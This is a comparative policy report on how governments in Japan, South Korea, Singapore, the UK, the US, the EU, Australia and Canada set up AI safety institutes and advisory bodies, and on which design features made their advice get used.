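One example shows why a government needs this kind of internal assessment. The institute's status report of 31 March 2026 described a free tool for testing AI systems that the institute had released the previous September. A week later, the Cabinet Office paper explained that the institute had paid NEC and other companies to develop an automatic testing tool, then published it under its own name. This appears to be the same tool. Hiring contractors is normal, but a minister who counted the institute's publications would have been misled about what its staff could do.

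The most specific proposals for fixing this came from the governing Liberal Democratic Party. In December 2025 one of its policy committees asked for five things:

1. a rise in staff from about 30 to 60;
2. secondees from every ministry;
3. freedom to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants;
4. joint oversight by the Cabinet Office, with stable annual funding;
5. an early AI summit in Japan.

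Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went further the same day and told ministers to aim for 200 staff, on the British model. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate) for the institute in a supplementary budget, up from ¥380 million in the previous year's.

This advice was usable because it named a number, a budget decision was open and the governing party wanted it. But the harder parts have taken longer. Japan's Cabinet Office planned to reach 60 staff within a year and 100 within three, but set no date for reaching 200. Joint oversight requires a change in the law. Ministries were discussing 13 secondees, most of them for administration, industry guidelines and liaison, so the institute still has to find its own testers. A supplementary budget is also a poor basis for permanent jobs, because the institute can't be sure of getting the same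 sum next year.

### Who has used the Japanese institute's work

The AI Security Subcommittee of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used the institute's survey of known attacks on AI systems as reference material at its first meeting. The survey therefore reached people working on policy, but it is unclear whether it changed their decisions.

The institute has had more direct influence on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The communications and economy ministries issue the guidelines, and the institute helps the economy ministry run the study group that updates them. The latest version came out in March 2026. The guidelines are voluntary, but a company that follows them may well change how it checks its systems. Because the institute helps to write them, its role is closer to drafting government policy than to persuading a government to accept outside advice.

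The institute also signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, on the day the company's chief executive met Takaichi. The two organisations agreed to share information about evaluations, develop tests together and exchange views on where the technology was going. Those terms do not guarantee the institute access to unreleased models. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to assess new products from companies that have signed such agreements, but it presented this as future work.

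Japan may soon need better testers. In July 2026 the cabinet revised its AI policy in response to the cyber risks of models such as Claude Mythos (Jiji Press, *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, 2026). In November a government working group considered a draft that would impose safety duties on companies whose AI exceeds a certain performance level. Under the draft, the government could order companies to comply and penalise those that refuse (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). Existing law lets the government investigate, guide and advise, but not issue such orders.

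California's law bases its threshold on the computation used to train a model, which a developer can calculate from its own records. A threshold based on performance would require someone to test what a model can do, and companies close to the threshold would have good reason to dispute the result. The institute is the obvious candidate to do the testing, but it would first have to become much better at it.

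### South Korea: a law and six evaluators

South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. Legislators then wrote the institute into law in Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, published in English by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The British, American and Australian institutes have no such place in law. The Act merged 19 bills and had support from both main parties, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, so the institute is not closely tied to one government.

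South Korea's institute has few testers despite the law. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, found that only six people were doing technical evaluations, and that the institute's budget and computing were far below those in Britain, the United States and Japan. The headline exaggerates the gap with Britain by comparing the six with 200 people, roughly the UK institute's whole staff. A fairer comparison is with its technical staff of just over 100, which is still about seventeen times as many.

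The shortage matters because the Act gave technical advisers more work as well as a legal basis. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with baseline duties on safety and transparency, and foreign companies that offer large-scale advanced AI in South Korea should assess whether they comply before they launch. The government needs help checking what those companies report. In July, the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) described problems with carrying out the Act as fixable.

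There is no clear public record of a ministry, regulator or company changing a decision because of the South Korean institute's tests. The institute may advise the science ministry privately, and the Act took effect only recently. Legal status makes an institute harder to abolish, but legislators can still leave it short of staff and computers.

### Singapore: a university centre with foreign users

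Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its national AI safety institute. The Edge Singapore reported that two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation, had already committed S$50 million over five years to research on digital trust, a wider field than testing frontier models. Singapore's national plan for AI research is worth more than S$1 billion, according to MDDI's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan* (2026), so the centre is a small part of a well-funded research community.

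The Singaporean institute's main users seem to be other institutes. With Japan and the UK, it led a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes Australia's part in the test, for which the department drew on researchers at CSIRO, the national science agency. The participants used what they learned to design a later test of AI agents, so the work of a small university centre changed how other governments test models.

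In Singapore, that work is harder to connect to a guardrail. The government promised during the 2026 budget debate to strengthen safeguards for frontier models step by step, according to Rajah &amp; Tann Asia's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI*. The institute could help decide what those safeguards should be, but no ministry has publicly linked one to the institute's tests.

### What a host supplies and what it costs

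Pay is the most obvious difference between hosts. Japan's institute has trouble hiring because of limits on public salaries, while a university or research laboratory can usually hire researchers on more familiar academic terms. Flexible terms don't help much without money, though. South Korea's institute has only six evaluators, even though its host is a large research organisation. Britain's institute recruits with special pay and exemptions from hiring rules, and has a big enough budget to use both.

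Hosts do not automatically supply computing power either. Japan's institute has partnerships with four national research organisations as well as its host, but in April 2026 it had no dedicated system for testing models. The partners had their own research, and the institute could not direct them. A government that expects a host to provide computing power should specify in writing how much the institute will get and who decides which project has priority.

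An institute hosted by a university can more easily publish awkward findings, because academics are used to publishing and their careers don't depend on a minister's approval. Singapore's institute still relies on public funders, who could decline to renew its grant. An institute inside a government department has less freedom to disagree in public, but it can see confidential papers and learn early that a decision is coming. Canada tried to get both advantages by keeping policy in the department and research outside it. But this separates the officials who know which question a minister needs answered from the people who do the research.

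Japan chose a host connected to almost every ministry, which seems the best arrangement for finding users but the worst for acting quickly. The institute has responded partly by cutting its teams from six in March 2026 to three by July, one of which combines evaluation and research. That should reduce internal delays, but it won't do much about delays from working with the twelve ministries.

### The international network and its joint tests

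A small institute can make up for some of what its host lacks by sharing work with other institutes. All four institutes belong to the ten-member international network, which first met in November 2024 and ran three joint tests over the following eight months.

The test of safety across languages shows why members cooperate. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, because developers do much of their safety work in English. The participants tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Malay, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. A single institute would have struggled to find enough people to check the translations and judge the answers. Because nine members took part, each could contribute speakers of its own languages and get results for all ten.

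The third test, in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The AI Security Institute explained that the aim was to improve the methods for testing agents and to agree on good practice. The results are therefore more useful for checking whether different institutes can run the same test and get comparable answers than for ranking models.

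The United States is not listed as a participant in either the language test or the agent test. This is a serious gap, because it hosts most frontier developers and its institute has its own agreements with them. Sharing methods doesn't give a small institute access to unreleased models. Each government has to negotiate that access with the companies, as Japan has begun to do with Anthropic.

Members also meet in smaller groups. In October 2026 the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop. Thirty people met over two days, and the South Koreans presented their work on attacking models that handle images as well as text (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). For an institute with six evaluators, a workshop of that size is an inexpensive way to have other specialists check its methods for mistakes. Japan's Cabinet Office hopes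 the network will also pass on news of foreign AI incidents that existing reporting channels miss. Such a channel would have been useful to Australia's institute after the Medicare breach.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed in San Diego in December 2025 to turn it into the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported the official reason as the need for the science of measuring AI to keep pace with the technology. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the change as one of mandate as well as name.

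The official reason is plausible, since the network's joint tests were already mostly about methods. Politics probably mattered too. The UK and US institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier in 2025, and the American institute had a new task of guarding against foreign regulation. Ten governments with different views on regulation could all accept the word "measurement". The Canadian, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes have kept "safety" in their names.

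The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote that the consensus there reflected much of its own work, including a draft guide to automated testing. It added that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is legitimate, and smaller institutes gain from good methods whoever writes them. But it means that the members with the most staff will probably write most of the methods, and smaller members may end up using tests designed around another country's priorities.

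When its members met in Seoul in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its guidance begins with defining what an evaluation is for and choosing tests to match. This follows one of the points members agreed on in February, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. This is useful for an institute with few staff, which can easily spend months running popular tests that don't help answer its government's questions.

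The network's methods can help a government measure how good a model is at fraud or hacking, but members have not agreed what level of either ability is unacceptable. If Japan adopts a law that imposes duties on companies based on a model's performance, its institute could use the network's guidance to choose and run the tests, but ministers would still have to set the level at which those duties begin.

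## Which design features go with advice being used

Governments mostly used advice about AI when someone was already drafting a law, a code or a set of questions and needed help with it. No other feature is as consistently linked to advice being used across the sixteen bodies in the table. The months run from a body's announcement, or from the law that created it, to its first members or newly appointed staff. "None" means the public record shows none.

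| Body | Legal basis | Host | Months to first members or staff | Access to unreleased models | Duty to publish | Duty to respond | A traced outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Expert Group | Minister's decision | Industry department | About 1 | None | None | None | Ten proposed guardrails, later dropped |
| Australian Advisory Body | Budget decision | Industry department | Never | None | None | None | None |
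| Australian institute | Ministers' decision | Industry department | About 6, to a head | Agreements; extent unclear | None | None | Took part in the Medicare review |
| UK institute | Ministers' decision | Cabinet Office | 6 at most | Voluntary | None | None | Burnham quoted its warning to MPs |
| US institute | Department's decision | NIST | 3 | Voluntary | None | None | Agreed to help federal buyers evaluate models |
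| US commission (NSCAI) | Act of Congress | Own staff | Within 5 | None | Open-records rules | None clear | At least 19 recommendations in one act |
| US advisory committee (NAIAC) | Act of Congress | Commerce Department | 15 | None | Open-records rules | None clear | None |
| US safety board (DHS) | Executive order | Homeland security department | 6 | None | Exempt | None | Voluntary framework |
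| California working group | Governor's request | Universities and a think tank | 0 | None | None, but published | None | SB 53 |
| EU code chairs | AI Act requires a code | EU AI Office | 2 | None | None, but published | Commission assesses the code | About two dozen companies signed |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act | EU AI Office | 22 | Can ask the Office for company data | Commission publishes most opinions | Two weeks to decide on an alert | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
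| Canadian institute | Government decision | Innovation department, two research bodies | Unclear | Unclear | None | None | Money for British-led alignment research |
| Canadian task force | Minister's decision | Innovation department | 0 | None | None | None | None proven |
| Japanese institute | Prime minister's decision | Public technology agency | 2 | None guaranteed | None | None | Helps update voluntary guidelines |
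| South Korean institute | AI Basic Act | State laboratory | Unclear | Unclear | None | None | None |
| Singaporean institute | Government decision | University centre | 0 (existing centre) | Unclear | None | None | Test methods that other institutes reused |

Only two of these outcomes, SB 53 and the EU code, set new guardrails for how developers behave, and companies can decline to sign the code.

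### Where each body failed first

The five questions for any advisory body concern appointment, information, wording, an open decision and an answer. Taken in that order, they show where each body first fell short:

1. **Appointment.** Australia's Advisory Body never had members. NAIAC and the EU panel got theirs too late for some of the work they were meant to do.
2. **Information.** The UK institute lost access to a new model in autumn 2026, and Australia's heard about the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. The Japanese, South Korean and Canadian institutes have had too few testers, or no record of running models.
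3. **Wording.** Australia's Expert Group helped to develop guardrails with no settled threshold. The US institute's evaluation of DeepSeek did not specify who should act, and California's group often listed options. Canada's task force worked from very broad questions.
4. **An open decision.** The DHS board had no bill or rule waiting for its framework, and nobody has publicly linked the Singaporean institute's tests to a domestic guardrail.
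5. **An answer.** NSCAI and the EU code chairs got this far, but Congress could ignore the commission and Meta could refuse the code.

The bodies that failed last in the order did have more influence than most. But California's group gave vague advice and still helped to produce a law, because a senator added the missing deadlines and definitions. Other people can repair vague advice if they want to use it, but they can do nothing with a panel that has no members. The order also does not show how serious each failure was. The UK institute had tested models for more than two years before a company withheld one at the White House's request, while Japan's still cannot test models by itself.

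### A law, a decision and a deadline

A law can fix a body's task, require ministers to go back to parliament if they want to abolish it, and specify who chooses its members. Congress specified who would choose NSCAI's members, and the commission had them within five months.

A founding law does little by itself to protect an advisory body. Congress created the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that legislators would not have to rely on the president's experts. The office had about 200 staff in the early 1990s, but Congress voted in 1995 to end its funding. Congress never repealed the founding act, so the office still exists in law, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020), a history written for the Congressional Research Service. South Korea's institute has a similar but less severe problem, with a secure legal basis but six evaluators.

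Comparative studies also suggest that governments find it easier to create bodies than to bind companies. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on AI evaluation across twenty jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. These figures cover what legal texts require, and what companies do can differ. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

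The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and worse on evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study measured whether arrangements existed but did not track whether anyone used the resulting advice.

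The case for tying a body to a pending decision is stronger. NSCAI could direct its advice at the annual defence bill and California's group at SB 53, while the EU code chairs were writing for companies that would soon face legal duties. The EU panel's first clear influence came when officials were already preparing questions for two developers. NAIAC covered many subjects but was not tied to a particular bill, and its recommendations are much harder to trace. Australia's Expert Group is the main counterexample, because it advised on guardrails that the government was considering and then dropped.

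Deadlines have a mixed record. The EU code had a deadline and came out long before members were appointed to the scientific panel, which had none. The Office of Technology Assessment's studies could take 18 months or more, and a former chairman of the House science committee complained that they often arrived after Congress had decided. But speed has drawbacks too. Canada's month-long task force relied on its members' own contacts. A deadline also has to apply to the right people. NAIAC's deadline covered its first report but didn't bind the department that had to appoint its members.

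### Technical staff and outside members

In-house staff can produce evidence that ministers could otherwise get only from the companies. They can also repeat a test when a model changes, as the UK institute did with Mythos Preview.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the documented roles of all ten members of the international network in its three joint testing exercises, to see who designed each exercise and who ran the models. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in two of the exercises. Canada and Kenya had no documented runs in any of the three, although both translated material and checked answers, and Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing.

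This division of roles matters for the quality of the results as well as for national pride. In the test of AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had Kiswahili speakers who could spot the mistakes, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring tools. A government that joins such exercises without running models may therefore learn less than its listing as a participant suggests. The records have gaps, and Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada and Kenya had chosen these roles.

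The argument against prioritizing technical staff is that the advice with the clearest effect on law came from people without laboratories. NSCAI, California's group and the EU code chairs never tested an unreleased model. They worked on what the rules should say, which test results rarely settle. Testing also influences public debate less when the results stay private, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting of government assessments as uncommon and limited.

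Outside members can disagree with a minister in public, and they let a government consult people it could never employ. But a government can easily leave them unappointed or dismiss them, as happened in Australia and with the DHS board, and many have ties to the industry they advise on. Governments also tend to rely on their goodwill. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, describes the scientists and other experts who advised ministers in the pandemic as "more often than not unpaid". Some faced abuse and threats. The EU panel also relies on its members' goodwill for any alert they start themselves.

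### Publishing advice and answering it

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings scientists together to advise ministers in a crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government published SAGE's minutes while an emergency was still under way for the first time, according to *COVID-19 and science advice on the ‘Grand Stage’*. By the end of April 2021, 684 of the group's papers and minutes were public, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*.

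Publishing the minutes helped the scientists, because critics had suspected the Prime Minister's adviser Dominic Cummings of steering the group, and the minutes showed that he had sat in on four meetings and played a minor role. But ministers still went against the group's advice after the first minutes came out in late May 2020. In July the government lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk, and in the autumn it imposed weak restrictions despite further warnings. Publishing advice mainly helps other people, such as MPs and journalists, see when a government has gone against it.

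There are also reasonable arguments for keeping some advice private. Published test results can help attackers, and advisers may be franker if they don't expect their doubts to be made public. But outsiders cannot check private advice, as has been the case with the US institute since June 2026.

No body in the table has a full duty to respond attached to its advice, although the EU panel comes close, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. The UK Government (2026) took about four months to reply to each of the Covid-19 inquiry's 19 recommendations. It refused to make assessments of children's rights a legal requirement because it thought officials would fill them in mechanically. It said only that it would "explore options" in response to the recommendation to recruit SAGE's experts through regular open calls, and pointed to the work of judging so many applications.

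The main benefit of requiring both answers is that readers can argue with them. But a reply can lack substance, or it can come too late to matter, as Australia's reply to its Senate committee on AI did. A duty to reply is probably worth little more than a convention if missing the deadline has no consequence.

### Independence and closeness

Closeness to ministers has helped some bodies and harmed others. The people who reviewed the Medicare breach worked for the Prime Minister's own department, and the government accepted everything they recommended. The DHS board was just as close to its secretary, and a new administration dismissed it in a day. The worry that closeness also costs a body its independence rests on four premises:

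1. Advisers are more useful when they know which decision a minister faces.
2. They learn this only through regular contact with the minister's office.
3. Regular contact gives the minister power over their jobs, money or information.
4. People under that power soften unwelcome advice, or outsiders suspect that they do.

If all four are true, anything that makes advice more useful also makes it less independent, or at least less trusted.

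Research on SAGE supports the claim about usefulness. Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency*, argued that SAGE would have benefited from more contact with politicians in early 2020. It concentrated on keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed, and nobody seems to have asked it what would happen if hospitals cleared beds by sending elderly patients back to care homes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* similarly found that SAGE's advice was fast and good, but that the government limited its effect by not stating clear objectives.

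However, advisers can work closely with politicians without being controlled by them. California's scholars knew which bill their work might inform, but neither Newsom nor Wiener paid their salaries. NSCAI's members had close ties to the politicians who nominated them, but the armed services committees could not rewrite their report. The third premise is therefore the weakest, and a government can address it when designing a body.

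The claim about softened advice is hard to test because successful pressure leaves no public trace. Freedman, who served on Britain's inquiry into the Iraq War, also described a problem that independence alone would not solve. Before the invasion, ministers asked intelligence officials how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons but never pressed them on whether it had any. The advice was wrong, but nobody senior challenged it because it was welcome. A minister told by an AI institute that a popular model is safe ought to ask what the testers could not check.

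Institutes also depend on companies because they need good relations with developers to get access to models. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* (2024) identified this as a reason to fear capture by the industry. Private evaluators have the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

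The usual remedies address different parts of the problem. A fixed term makes it harder for a minister to punish a director for an unwelcome finding. The law let the Office of Technology Assessment's board appoint a director for up to six years, but the board could also remove the director early. A fixed term also doesn't help if the body loses its funding. A rule that advice must be published by a certain date makes it easier to detect when advice has been softened, especially if advisers can publish a dissent. A deadline for replies keeps a minister from ignoring advice that has reached the right official.

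Balanced oversight does not always protect an advisory body from accusations of bias. The office's board had six senators and six House members, with equal numbers from each party, and the office avoided recommending particular policies. Conservatives still accused it of bias after it doubted that President Reagan's missile defence plan would work. The accusation may have been unfair, but it added to complaints about slow reports and duplicated work, and the office had too few defenders when a new majority looked for savings.

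### Did governments already want to act?

Political priorities, rather than design, could explain most of the table. Newsom had promised guardrails before his scholars started work, Burnham had put AI on his agenda before the UK institute wrote to him, and Australia's ministers were already planning standards when the Medicare review reported. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) attributes Britain's move away from AI safety in 2025 to alignment with American priorities, which was unrelated to the UK institute's design.

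SAGE is a better test of whether design matters than any of the AI bodies, because its basic design stayed much the same while ministers became less willing to follow its advice. In March 2020 all four governments in the UK received clear advice to lock down and did so. In the autumn the government in London resisted similar advice, and ministers in Northern Ireland chose four weeks of restrictions after being advised that six were necessary. The comparison is imperfect because by autumn everyone knew the harm a lockdown did. But the difference is hard to explain by the group's membership, legal basis or distance from ministers.

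Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2025), in *Bespoke science*, extend the political explanation to committee design. They studied the pandemic committees of Italy, Britain, the United States, Poland, Uganda and Sweden, recording whether each one's membership and mandate were narrow or broad. They argue that governments prefer temporary committees because they can choose the members, set the question and disband the group. They also argue that if politics forces governments to appoint a wide range of people, they give the committee a minor task.

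Some of the AI cases fit the study's explanation. Australia gave up a permanent panel in favour of "targeted consultations", and Canada appointed a temporary task force although it already had a standing council. NSCAI doesn't fit well, because Congress gave it a broad task and let both parties choose its members. Five of the six countries in the study set up temporary committees, so, as its authors acknowledge, it is better at suggesting a cause than proving one. It also explains why a government chooses a certain kind of committee, not whether the government later follows the advice.

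None of the sixteen cases clearly shows advisers persuading a government to adopt a guardrail it had opposed, so the political explanation is right on the most important point. But a government that is willing to act still needs a workable rule. Congress wanted to build up military AI, for example, but probably would not have thought of changing the recruits' aptitude test without NSCAI. Design matters most after a government has decided to act, because it then needs advice within weeks, which is too little time to create a good source of it.

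Governments can also follow advice that turns out to be poor. Freedman found that ministers were following the scientific advice when they delayed the first lockdown. The Covid-19 inquiry cited modelling in which locking down a week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020.

### The limits of sixteen cases

Sixteen bodies are too few to isolate the effect of any one of the eight features. The features also occur together. NSCAI had a statute, well-connected members, draft laws and an annual bill, and any of these could explain why its advice was used. The cases are not independent either, since several governments copied the UK institute and some of the same experts advised both California and the EU.

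The selection of cases is also a problem, because the table covers bodies that left a lot of documents, often because someone was angry enough to demand them or a law required open records. A panel that quietly persuaded a minister would be very hard to detect, so the table probably understates the influence of institutes that advise companies and officials in private. The table also covers only wealthy places. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes too, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and their experience could be different. Many of the outcomes are only months old, and Australia's regulator or the EU panel's first alert could change these findings within a year.

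### Choices for a government starting now

| Choice | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the body to a bill, budget or code already in preparation, and name the official who will use its advice | Less attention to problems that no one is working on yet | The strongest here, though hard to separate from political will |
| Set a legal deadline for appointments, and keep the old panel until the new one starts | Less time to balance and vet members | Moderate: Australia, NAIAC and the EU panel all lost time or influence through delay |
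| Hire technical staff on special pay, able to run models themselves | Tens of millions of pounds a year on the British scale | Good for producing evidence, weak for changing guardrails |
| Give testers a legal right to see models and incident reports | Developers may share less informally, or release models elsewhere | Good that voluntary access can fail, little that a legal right works better |
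| Add a small, paid outside panel that publishes its members' interests | Time spent on conflicts, and some public disagreement | Moderate: several panels shaped texts, but ministers dismissed others easily |
| Publish advice by a set date, with a confidential annex | More guarded wording | Moderate for public scrutiny, weak for making ministers act |
| Require a reasoned reply within about three months | Officials' time, and some empty replies | Weak, because hardly any AI body has had one |
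| Put the mandate, the director's term and several years' funding in law | Slower to change as AI changes | Weak to moderate: a law protects a body's existence better than its money |

A government with little money should start with the appointment deadline, a named user for the advice and the duty to reply, because all three are cheap and a minister can promise them before parliament passes any law. It could join the international network's tests at first, provided it asks to run some of the models itself. The legal right of access is the hardest choice for a small country, because a developer can stay out of a small market without losing much revenue. Such a government would probably do better to copy a larger country's access rules or negotiate together with its neighbours.
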